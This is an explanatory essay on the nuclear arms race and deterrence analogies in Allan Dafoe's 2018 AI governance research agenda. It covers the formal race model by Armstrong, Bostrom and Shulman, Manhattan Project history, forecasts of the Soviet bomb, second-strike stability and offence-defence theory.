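# Nuclear Arms Race and Deterrence Analogies in Allan Dafoe's 2018 AI Governance Research Agenda

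## What the 2018 agenda is and where it refers to nuclear weapons

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions through which people decide how to build and use artificial intelligence. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), Allan Dafoe set out research questions for the field, which had very few researchers at the time. He compares advanced AI with nuclear weapons or nuclear energy in several places, and in several others he discusses the possibility that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Most of the comparisons are a sentence or less, and many are questions.

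Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale when he began this work. His earlier research was on the causes of war, including reputation and honour as motives. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, that he had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure. The success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016 convinced him not to wait. He approached Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group concerned with extreme risks to humanity, and in 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) there, which later became independent. GovAI, which published the agenda, reported having five full-time researchers in its 2018 annual report and described the agenda as the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field's problems (GovAI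 2018).

The first draft of the agenda dates from July 2017 and version 1.0 from 27 August 2018. In the preface, Dafoe explains that he concentrates on extreme risks because they are often urgent, because markets are less likely to deal with them, and because his intended readers prioritize extreme stakes. He adds that this focus doesn't necessarily mean extreme dangers are probable. He also disclaims completeness and authority, noting that the text covers topics beyond his expertise and that some single sentences stand for a large body of thought. The nuclear passages are mostly compressed in this way. They refer to the case that AI resembles nuclear weapons, and to the objections, without working out the case in full.

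The agenda groups its questions into three research clusters. The *technical landscape* covers what AI systems can do, how fast they may improve and how hard it is to make them safe. *AI politics* covers competition and cooperation among companies, governments and publics. *AI ideal governance* covers the institutions that humanity would build if it could cooperate well enough. All the nuclear comparisons appear in the introductory pages and the first two clusters.

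Readers need only a few dates to follow the agenda's nuclear references. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, but the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, was founded in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against each other's missiles.

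### The comparisons in order

The table lists the passages in which Dafoe uses nuclear history to make a claim or ask a question about AI. It includes Sputnik, which was not a weapon, because it was part of the Cold War arms competition.

| Page | The passage | The claim about AI that it serves | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI could change welfare, wealth or power as much as the nuclear revolution did | The governance of AI deserves urgent attention | Assertion |
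| 12 | What could be the "AI Sputnik" moments for various actors? | Concern about AI may arrive suddenly | Open question |
| 25 | Engineers work hard to stop reactors melting down and bombs exploding by accident | Safe advanced AI will plausibly take substantial effort | Illustration |
| 32 | Humanity has muddled through with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy | Humanity may get the risks of AI small enough without ever fixing the incentives | One view among several on a list |
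| 39 | Public opinion brought bans on nuclear energy, and Sputnik redirected US technology policy | The public can move AI policy against the wishes of elites | Assertion about history, leading to questions |
| 44 | The arms race "for and with nuclear weapons" is one precedent among several | Past races may help to explain an AI race | Open question |
| 45 | Could a Sputnik moment or an "Einstein-Szilard letter" spark a race? | Single events may start or intensify a race | Open question |
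| 46–47 | The IAEA and the Atomic Development Authority lend their names to models of oversight | A third party could help states to avoid a race | Illustration |
| 47 | What can researchers learn from the Baruch Plan and the ABM Treaty? | The history of arms control may guide the design of such bodies | Open question |

The first and boldest comparison is one of scale. Dafoe writes that AI experts see about a 10 percent chance within one decade, and about 25 percent within two, of AI capabilities that could have effects comparable to the nuclear revolution "or even the industrial revolution". The percentages come from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, Dafoe and others, which asked when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks, so the comparison with the nuclear revolution is Dafoe's own. He cautions in a footnote that the forecasts are not especially reliable, since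 nobody knows how well calibrated the respondents are and they are not experts in forecasting.

Scholars of international relations use "nuclear revolution" for the change that nuclear weapons brought to relations between great powers. The phrase therefore suits AI's effects on power better than its effects on welfare or wealth. Dafoe made a related point to Wiblin and Harris, saying that nuclear energy was useful but never crucially so, whereas AI seems on track to transform every sector of the economy. The word "even" in the agenda also implies that the nuclear revolution is the lesser comparison. A few pages later, when Dafoe considers what AI might do over the whole century, he compares it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions and leaves out the nuclear one. He made a stronger claim in *AI Governance* (2022), his opening chapter for an Oxford handbook, which describes the possible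 effects of AI over the coming decades as "greater than the nuclear revolution or industrial revolution".

The accident comparison is much more modest. Dafoe observes that a lot of engineering effort goes into making sure that bridges stay up, car brakes work, hospitals give patients the right medicines, nuclear plants do not melt down and nuclear bombs do not go off unintentionally. He concludes that advanced AI will plausibly need substantial effort too. Reactors and bombs are two of his five examples, and the point would hold without them. In a footnote, Dafoe adds that even the nuclear safety record involved considerable organisational effort and many close calls, and he cites histories of nuclear accidents by Scott Sagan and Eric Schlosser. The nuclear case therefore suggests that making AI safe will take hard work, but it is weak evidence that hard work will be enough.

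That footnote bears on the "muddle through" passage seven pages later, which is easy to misread as Dafoe's own opinion. He is sorting the views that people hold about how difficult it is to build safe advanced AI. On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the cost of building the system. On the medium view it costs 10 to 100 percent, and people who hold this view disagree about whether anyone will pay:

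- Some think that companies already have the right incentives, since no company wants its nuclear plant to melt down.
- Others expect a few accidents to correct the incentives, through lawsuits, regulation and pressure from consumers.
- Others again think that the incentives will never be right and that humanity will probably get by anyway, as it has with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.
- The pessimists expect the desire for profit and power, along with overconfidence, to deprive developers of the patience that safety needs.

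On the hard view, making a system safe costs more than building it, and Dafoe compares the task to landing on the moon without a test launch. He also lists "we don't know" as an answer and does not choose among the answers.

Nuclear history gives some support to muddling through, because nuclear weapons have existed for seven decades under imperfect incentives without a nuclear war. But this is a single history, and the close calls suggest that it could have gone otherwise. The comparison also leaves out a condition that Dafoe attaches to the more hopeful view about accidents, which is that recoverable accidents have to come before unrecoverable ones. Reactor accidents have been recoverable, at least for humanity as a whole, but the optimists and pessimists on his list disagree about whether accidents with advanced AI would be. The comparison also seems to have been dispensable, since Dafoe's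 slides for a 2017 machine learning workshop, *Governing the AI Revolution*, contain an earlier version of the same scale that includes the moon landing but nothing nuclear.

In discussing public opinion, Dafoe describes the launch of Sputnik at more length than any other episode from this period. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not significant, but failed. Within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and set up the research agency ARPA (now DARPA). Dafoe concludes that public opinion does not merely reflect what elites want. He recommends anticipating how people might react to AI through scenario-based surveys and studies of groups that have already lived through a shock, such as sudden job losses.

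Dafoe mentions bans on nuclear energy alongside Sputnik. Public alarm held back reactor technology in the first case and increased government spending on technology in the second. Both examples support the claim that the public matters, but they give little help in predicting whether a frightening event in AI would lead to restrictions or to a crash programme, and Dafoe leaves that open.

The other comparisons concern rivalry between states and how to contain it. Dafoe asks what researchers can learn from the nuclear arms race, and whether an AI race might begin with something like the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein, at Leo Szilard's urging, alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. He names one of four models of international oversight partly after the IAEA, and the strongest after the Atomic Development Authority, a UN body proposed by American officials in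 1946 that would have owned and run all dangerous atomic activities.

### AI as a possible cause of nuclear war

The agenda also discusses existing nuclear weapons directly, rather than as an analogy for AI. Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and the second is great-power war, with the word "nuclear" in parentheses. With AI, a state might be tempted to strike first, or a crisis might move too fast for people to manage. Two pages later he lists the security of nuclear retaliation among the things AI could alter, and he returns to nuclear conflict in a passage on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks.

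The fullest of these passages comes in the chapter on AI safety. Dafoe distinguishes accident risks, which arise from a particular AI system, from systemic risks, which arise among many competing and cooperating agents. His example of a systemic risk is inadvertent nuclear war. AI could lead to such a war without malfunctioning or being misused, if it changed the military situation faster than states could develop the understandings, norms and institutions to manage it. Deterrence, which prevents an attack by ensuring that the attacker would lose more than it gained, likewise appears in the agenda mainly as an existing arrangement that AI might upset, and hardly at all as a model for managing AI.

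Dafoe's 2017 slides already separated the two uses. They list nuclear stability among the extreme challenges from near-term AI, along with mass unemployment and surveillance. Their lists of suggested case studies include nuclear power and the Baruch Plan, as well as cryptography, the space race, medical trials and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

The difference between the comparison and the causal claim matters because different evidence counts against each. Someone can challenge the comparison by showing that AI and nuclear weapons differ in the relevant respect, for instance because AI is cheap to copy or useful to every business. This doesn't weaken the causal claim, since AI could resemble electricity in every economically important way and still help a navy find an enemy's missile submarines. Judging the causal claim requires knowledge of sensors, missiles and command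 systems.

### Other analogies and their limits

Dafoe also compares AI to technologies other than nuclear weapons. In the first sentence of the agenda's abstract, he calls AI a general purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through most of the economy. In the passage on races, directly after the nuclear example, he asks about analogies with industrialization, electrification and computerization, which were more gradual. He then asks in what ways each analogy fails, including both the arms races and the gradual transformations. In the chapter on economics, he calls the gradual ones "partial analogies".

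Whether nuclear weapons or electrification is the better analogy for AI depends largely on how quickly transformative capabilities arrive. Dafoe allows that they may come gradually over decades, which would give people time to anticipate and govern them, or suddenly, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. A sudden arrival would be more like that of nuclear weapons in 1945, with one project ahead and everyone else reacting. A gradual one would be more like electrification, with many firms and governments adapting at different speeds and no single moment at which to negotiate. Dafoe leaves the speed of progress as a research question, so the agenda cannot settle which analogy is better.

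Dafoe was blunter about the differences in interviews. In May 2018, three months before version 1.0, he told Wiblin and Harris that his work was part of an older conversation about dangerous technologies but more than a continuation of it, because AI's challenges are "radically different" from those of nuclear weapons. Later that year, he told the *Journal of International Affairs* that researchers may be able to draw important lessons from past attempts to govern nuclear technology, biotechnology and aviation, and that failures such as the Baruch Plan are worth studying too. But he warned that many such examples might be "of limited transferability" to AI, since its development involves a different set of nations, private actors, and considerably broader stakes and interests. He also said that unambiguous successes in governing technology are historically rare, which may partly explain why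 researchers keep returning to the nuclear case.

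## How the agenda uses the nuclear arms race

Dafoe argues that advanced AI could bring extreme power and wealth to whoever controls it, and he considers it plausible that states will race to get it if they expect military or economic advantages. He defines a technology race as one in which there are large gains from being ahead of others. Competitors in such a race have strong incentives to trade away other values, such as safety and transparency, for a better chance of winning. Dafoe worries most about deployment. A high degree of caution before deploying powerful systems may be close to necessary and sufficient for making them safe, and competitors who gain a lot by moving first will feel pressure to be less cautious than they should be.

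The agenda makes this argument without nuclear history, which it introduces afterwards as one source of insight into how races begin and develop. Its phrase "for and with nuclear weapons" covers two rather different contests. The race *for* the bomb began soon after the discovery of fission in December 1938, and its goal was a working weapon. The race *with* the bomb had no set endpoint, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Dafoe's definition fits both contests, but his worry about too little caution before deployment mainly concerns the first kind, in which someone hurries to finish an untried technology.

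Dafoe describes two possible sparks for an AI race, a "Sputnik moment" that would move publics and an "Einstein-Szilard letter" that would move leaders. He thinks AlphaGo was the closest thing to an AI Sputnik so far, though mostly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where Go is esteemed. The letter is a weaker example of a spark than its fame suggests, because leaders heard the warning in 1939 but committed themselves only once they had good reason to think a bomb would work. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a report for GovAI, that the letter led to a badly run committee that spent about $15 million in three years. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Much of the change was due to a British report of July 1941, which made the case that a bomb was practical. The head of the American committee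 filed the report away, and the scientists didn't see it until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

### The model behind the argument

The causal mechanism comes from a formal model, which Dafoe cites in a footnote. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They call this an arms race, but they don't discuss nuclear weapons. The model has four ingredients:

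- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. If the team wins, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Taking precautions therefore slows a team down.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

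Suppose that everyone's capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will hold back as long as the first amount is no greater than the second, which means that the leader can afford safety of at most

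*s* = *Δ*/*e*

or complete safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with safety of just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it expects from letting the leader win. With a gap of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could choose complete safety. If the gap stayed at 0.2 and enmity rose to 1, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

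This is the clearest basis for the proposition, which Dafoe calls plausible and important, that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe writes that if close races are the risky ones, it would arguably be better for leading developers to stop their capabilities from spreading.

More competitors also tend to raise the risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, again with everything public, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when there are five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward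 speed.

All of this follows from the assumptions, above all that a team can work faster by taking less care over safety and that carelessness in building the technology causes the disaster. The second assumption fits the atomic bomb badly, because the main danger was that somebody would use the bomb on purpose, and the one dropped on Hiroshima worked as intended.

One episode that does fit began in the summer of 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who led the work and later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk such a reaction at all. In the model's terms, Compton's enmity was below 1. Further calculations convinced the group that the reaction was impossible, and the project went ahead.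 Ord credits them with taking the danger seriously, but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. He is also unsure how far to trust their calculations. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos misjudged how one isotope of lithium would behave, and the Castle Bravo test exploded with three times the predicted force. So the race didn't stop the scientists from checking, but the secrecy that came with it weakened the check.

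### Is a narrow lead the dangerous kind?

Dafoe asks whether the proposition about narrow leads is robust. He cites a paper that seems to point the other way, Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), and describes it as a model in which a race is most intense when the racers are far apart. Hörner's findings are a little more complicated than that. He studied two firms that repeatedly try to innovate and found that competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead, and also when it is behind and wants to keep its rival from pulling further ahead.

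Hörner's model also doesn't directly contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because its firms choose how hard to work, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how much safety to give up. A wide gap could make the laggard work very hard and still let the leader be careful.

A wide lead is only reassuring if the trailing teams can't win. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most capable team always wins, so carelessness by the others doesn't matter. In real projects, a trailing team might win through luck. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. People playing a simplified game are a poor stand-in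 for governments or large companies, but the result gives a reason to worry about the second-placed competitor as well as the first. Widening the leader's margin could make the leader safer and its rivals more reckless.

### How well can a leader know its rivals?

Competitors can follow the advice to keep a wide margin only if they can measure that margin. Dafoe asks how confident a leading team can be about its rivals' performance, and about keeping a lead it knows it has. Nuclear history is most useful on these questions.

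Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. In the two-team example above, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, 67 percent when everything is public, and 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability. That ordering depends on the numbers used, and at high enmity private information can be safer than public. Ignorance helps in the model because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting a corner would win the race.

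Ord tested this against the wartime record and found an episode that contradicts it. After achieving a chain reaction in late 1942, American scientists, who knew very little about the German programme, began to fear that Germany had done so years earlier and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943, some of the leading American scientists were working out the theory of such a weapon, including which isotopes the human body would absorb best. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

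The German bomb programme as a whole is a more important case, but harder to interpret. Germany had political backing earlier than the United States did, and in April 1942, three months before the Americans, its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed. But they didn't press for a large expansion, and the government gave the research a lower priority that year. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Meanwhile, the Manhattan Project grew to employ about one in every thousand Americans, in large part because its scientists feared a German bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

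According to Ord, better intelligence might have prevented or delayed the bomb, but it might also have hastened it. Some American scientists might have stopped if they had learned of the German decision in 1942. Before then, accurate news would probably have made the Americans hurry, and Germany would very likely have expanded its own programme if it had known about the American one. Ord concludes that news of a close rival speeds a race up and news of a distant one slows it down, but that it is difficult to say which effect is larger on average. He also thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew, since the Nazis spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and so could have afforded a bomb.

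The Americans made a similar mistake about missiles after Sputnik, which had understandably alarmed the public. In the late 1950s, US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to close the "missile gap". According to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a new secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

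Leaders can also err in the opposite direction. After 1945, American officials had a real lead and badly wanted to know how long it would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of their forecasts. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, usually gave the longest. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, reports that he expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb. According to War on the Rocks, he was still telling magazine readers in 1948 that it would take at least a decade. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

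| Forecaster | Date | Time until a Soviet bomb | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Possibly within 4 years (any country) | 1948 |
| Groves | Mid-1945 | 20 years | 1965 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
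| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Groves | June 1948 | At least a decade, even with American blueprints | 1955 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably 5 years, at the earliest 2 | 1953 |
| *Actual test* | | | *August 1949* |

Groves had more secret information than anyone else on the list, and Gordin explains that this contributed to his error. Groves knew that the United States and its partners had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and as an engineer he thought the main obstacle was industrial. He was right that uranium and factories would slow the Soviet project most, but he didn't account for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to build the bomb anyway. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly because they overlooked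 the obstacles Groves had seen.

These errors mattered for policy because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, officials worked out their approach to international control largely believing that a Soviet bomb was many years away.

Espionage is perhaps the most worrying part of the analogy for AI. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years on its bomb. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within about two months to two years, despite the security at Los Alamos. If AI secrets leak at a similar rate, a leading developer may have hardly any lead left after building a powerful system, so it can't count on using that lead to make the system safe. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside capabilities research. Secrecy can even help a rival, as when Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb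 because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals.

### Stopping when a rival stops

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a single choice, so it can't show what happens when one competitor quits and the other finds out late. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take up that problem in *Racing to Ruin* and examine why an enforceable pause is hard to get even when competitors would support one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The model has two firms, or possibly two states, whose most advanced technology carries a risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Each firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has built, though its profits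 may shrink if its rival continues. Once the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends, though both may still go further than a monopolist would. If there is a delay, each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. With a long enough delay, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. With a short enough delay, both eventually stop, and the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

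Germany cut back its bomb project in 1942, but American intelligence took about two more years, until 1944, to establish that there would be no German bomb in time. The United States then continued its own project, whereas a firm in the model would have stopped. By that time the bomb had other uses, against Japan and as a way of impressing the Soviet Union. The money already spent also mattered. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. A project that begins as a response to a rival can continue after the rival has cut back, and verification alone would not prevent that.

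Fudenberg and Koh's model and the two executives' remarks make it plausible that competition is already making AI companies move faster than they would like. The remarks are weaker evidence that companies are skipping safety precautions, because executives can regret the pace even if their companies have skipped none.

### Objections to calling it a race

Dafoe also asks how far policymakers and publics already think in terms of a race. He cites *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper in which Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh object that talk of a race can itself help to cause one. Fudenberg and Koh give this some indirect support. In one version of their model, each firm suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, even when neither is of that type. A government that keeps announcing its determination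 to win could create this suspicion.

Careful language may prevent an unnecessary race, but it won't remove the incentives to race if the gains from winning really are large. The atomic programmes were secret, so public rhetoric had little to do with them. In the memorandum that started the British programme, two refugee physicists working in private argued that Germany might also think of building an atomic bomb and that the best answer was a similar bomb.

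How much a country gains by leading in AI depends on what sort of technology AI is. Zaidi and Dafoe note that, unlike early nuclear technology, AI is developed mostly by private companies, is already used by businesses around the world, and has lower barriers to entry. In these respects it looks more like electricity, which Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding later argued is a better guide to AI's military effects. Countries could benefit from electricity without having invented it, provided they had the engineers and industries to use it. If AI is similar, a few months' lead at the frontier is worth less than the race argument assumes, and there is less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

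The agenda discusses economic competition, in which states support national AI champions, separately from military competition. Dafoe expects security concerns to dominate once AI offers a strategic military benefit. The nuclear comparison would then be more apt, but still imperfect. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a competitor would have enough.

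## What the agenda takes from deterrence theory

Dafoe borrows several concepts that deterrence theorists use to judge how likely rivals are to fight, such as the security of nuclear retaliation and the offence-defence balance, and he asks how AI might change each of them. He doesn't propose that AI powers should deter one another. The word "deterrence" occurs only once in the agenda, in a footnote that gives the title of an article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press.

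### Why retaliation has to survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. Suppose a country has 400 warheads. If a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of them, 80 would survive, and hardly any gain would be worth the retaliation. If the attack would destroy 99 percent, only 4 would survive, and an enemy leader might gamble on stopping them, especially in a crisis when the country seemed about to strike first.

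The share of warheads that survives an attack matters more than the size of the arsenal. If an attack destroys 80 percent of the warheads, doubling the arsenal from 400 to 800 would leave 160 instead of 80, which barely changes the attacker's calculation. If an attack destroys 99 percent, the country would need 8,000 warheads to have 80 left. A breakthrough in finding missiles and submarines could therefore restart an arms race between countries that had been satisfied with their arsenals.

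Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explain how AI could cause such a breakthrough. Better collection and processing of data might let some states track, and perhaps destroy, missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. A state that fears for its forces has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive, so a war could start this way even if neither side used autonomous weapons.

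Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. An attacker would need near-perfect success, because even a 95 percent success rate would leave 20 of the 400 warheads. But the pressure to escalate comes from fear, and a government could fear for its submarines well before anyone could reliably find them.

They call this kind of danger *structural risk*, which develops the agenda's idea of systemic risk. It comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, which helped cause the war even though the trains worked as intended. The idea implies that replacing one reckless leader or fixing one faulty system may leave the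 danger largely unchanged, and that states may have to change the situation together.

### Power shifts and speed

A rapid shift in power could lead to preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists trace this to a *commitment problem*, meaning that the rising state can't bind itself to be generous once it is strong.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. In five years, one of them will have advanced AI and an 80 percent chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 70 to that country, so its rival can't expect more than 30 from a peaceful settlement. The rival does better by fighting today. Both countries would prefer a permanent, equal split to fighting today, since it is worth 50 to each, but the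 rising country would gain by breaking the deal in five years.

Dafoe also asks whether AI could ease this problem, for example by adjudicating contracts that contain costly commitments, and whether it could mediate disputes. So he doesn't assume that AI is bad for stability.

Dafoe's other worry in the agenda is that AI could make crises escalate faster than people can manage. He later used Paul Scharre's term "flash war" for this, by analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices. He notes in the agenda that automated safety mechanisms stopped the crash, not people intervening in real time. Rival armed forces have no similar shared mechanism to stop an escalation.

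### Why the United States did not strike first

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build them. The theory predicts that a country in the American position will be tempted to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the idea had considerable support. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force. The military analyst George Fielding Eliot wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war.

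Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no attack came:

- The public was tired of war, and some policymakers thought that an unprovoked attack was against American principles.
- The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, as well as problems with assembling and delivering them.
- Military planners knew too little about Soviet facilities to choose targets.
- A limited strike would probably have led to a general war, in which the Soviet army would likely have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.
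- Officials were so confident of their lead that many opposed even a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

Soviet divisions in Europe thus helped deter a strike, as the threat of nuclear retaliation did later. The last reason may be American ignorance, which also led to such poor forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about Soviet progress and had known where the facilities were. AI could remove this restraint if it gives governments a clearer view of their rivals' projects. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, though, that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so the reasoning of the people involved is better evidence than the absence of a strike.

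### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The agenda calls a technology defence-biased if attacking costs more than defending for a given goal. Where attack is easier, states are more exposed to the *security dilemma*, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes others feel less safe. Dafoe writes that defence-biased technology generally makes a world with several powers more stable.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward exception. Deterrence works when an enemy's missiles are hard to destroy and one's own cities are hard to protect, so a treaty limiting missile defences could make both superpowers safer. This is why the words "for a given goal" matter. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) stress that an offence-defence balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They also separate this balance from the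 advantage of striking first, which the agenda had treated as a form of offence bias.

Their main question is what happens when both sides invest more. This matters for AI because software is cheap to copy and improve, so AI may multiply existing capabilities rather than create new ones. One of their models concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random, the attacker can expect to have

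*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. Take a system with 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds 2 flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. If each finds 5, the number rises to 2.5. At 8 it falls back to 1.6, and at 10 it is zero, because the defender has found everything. More investment first helps the attacker, who exploits the gaps, and then the defender, who closes them.

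Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a defensive line and large ones fill it. The model of software flaws leaves out any new flaws that are introduced. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Missile defence is probably different. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship defending itself against missiles, and argue that interceptors would get in each other's way before they could form a complete barrier. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. Their formula also shows how a defence that would be inadequate against most of an arsenal might be enough to stop the warheads left after a successful first strike. Suppose that the attacker in the earlier example has 80 interceptors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If 80 warheads survive the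 first strike, the attacker can use one interceptor against each, and about 16 get through. If only 4 survive, it can use twenty against each, and practically none get through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to say whether these shifts would make war more or less likely, since scholars disagree about whether easier attack is always destabilizing. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) supports that caution with a model in which states are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when attack has a moderate one. In the latter case, states must arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that do occur are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This last result is hard to apply to nuclear war, which could be very short and still ruinous.

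### Where the value of nuclear weapons levels off

The example of the 400 warheads also shows why nuclear weapons have diminishing strategic value. Once 80 warheads would survive any attack, the next hundred add little safety, and a country can have fewer than its rival and still deter it. Zaidi and Dafoe don't see such a plateau in AI. In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe writes that the 300th warhead adds little, which is why China kept its arsenal below 300 for nearly six decades, whereas AI may have a "persistently steep strategic gradient", meaning that each further advance brings a large advantage. That would encourage more racing and make the balance of power more volatile.

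The contrast is important but slightly oversimplified. The superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, so a plateau doesn't reliably stop a race. China has since expanded its arsenal well beyond 300 warheads. The plateau also lasts only as long as retaliation is secure, and AI might change that.

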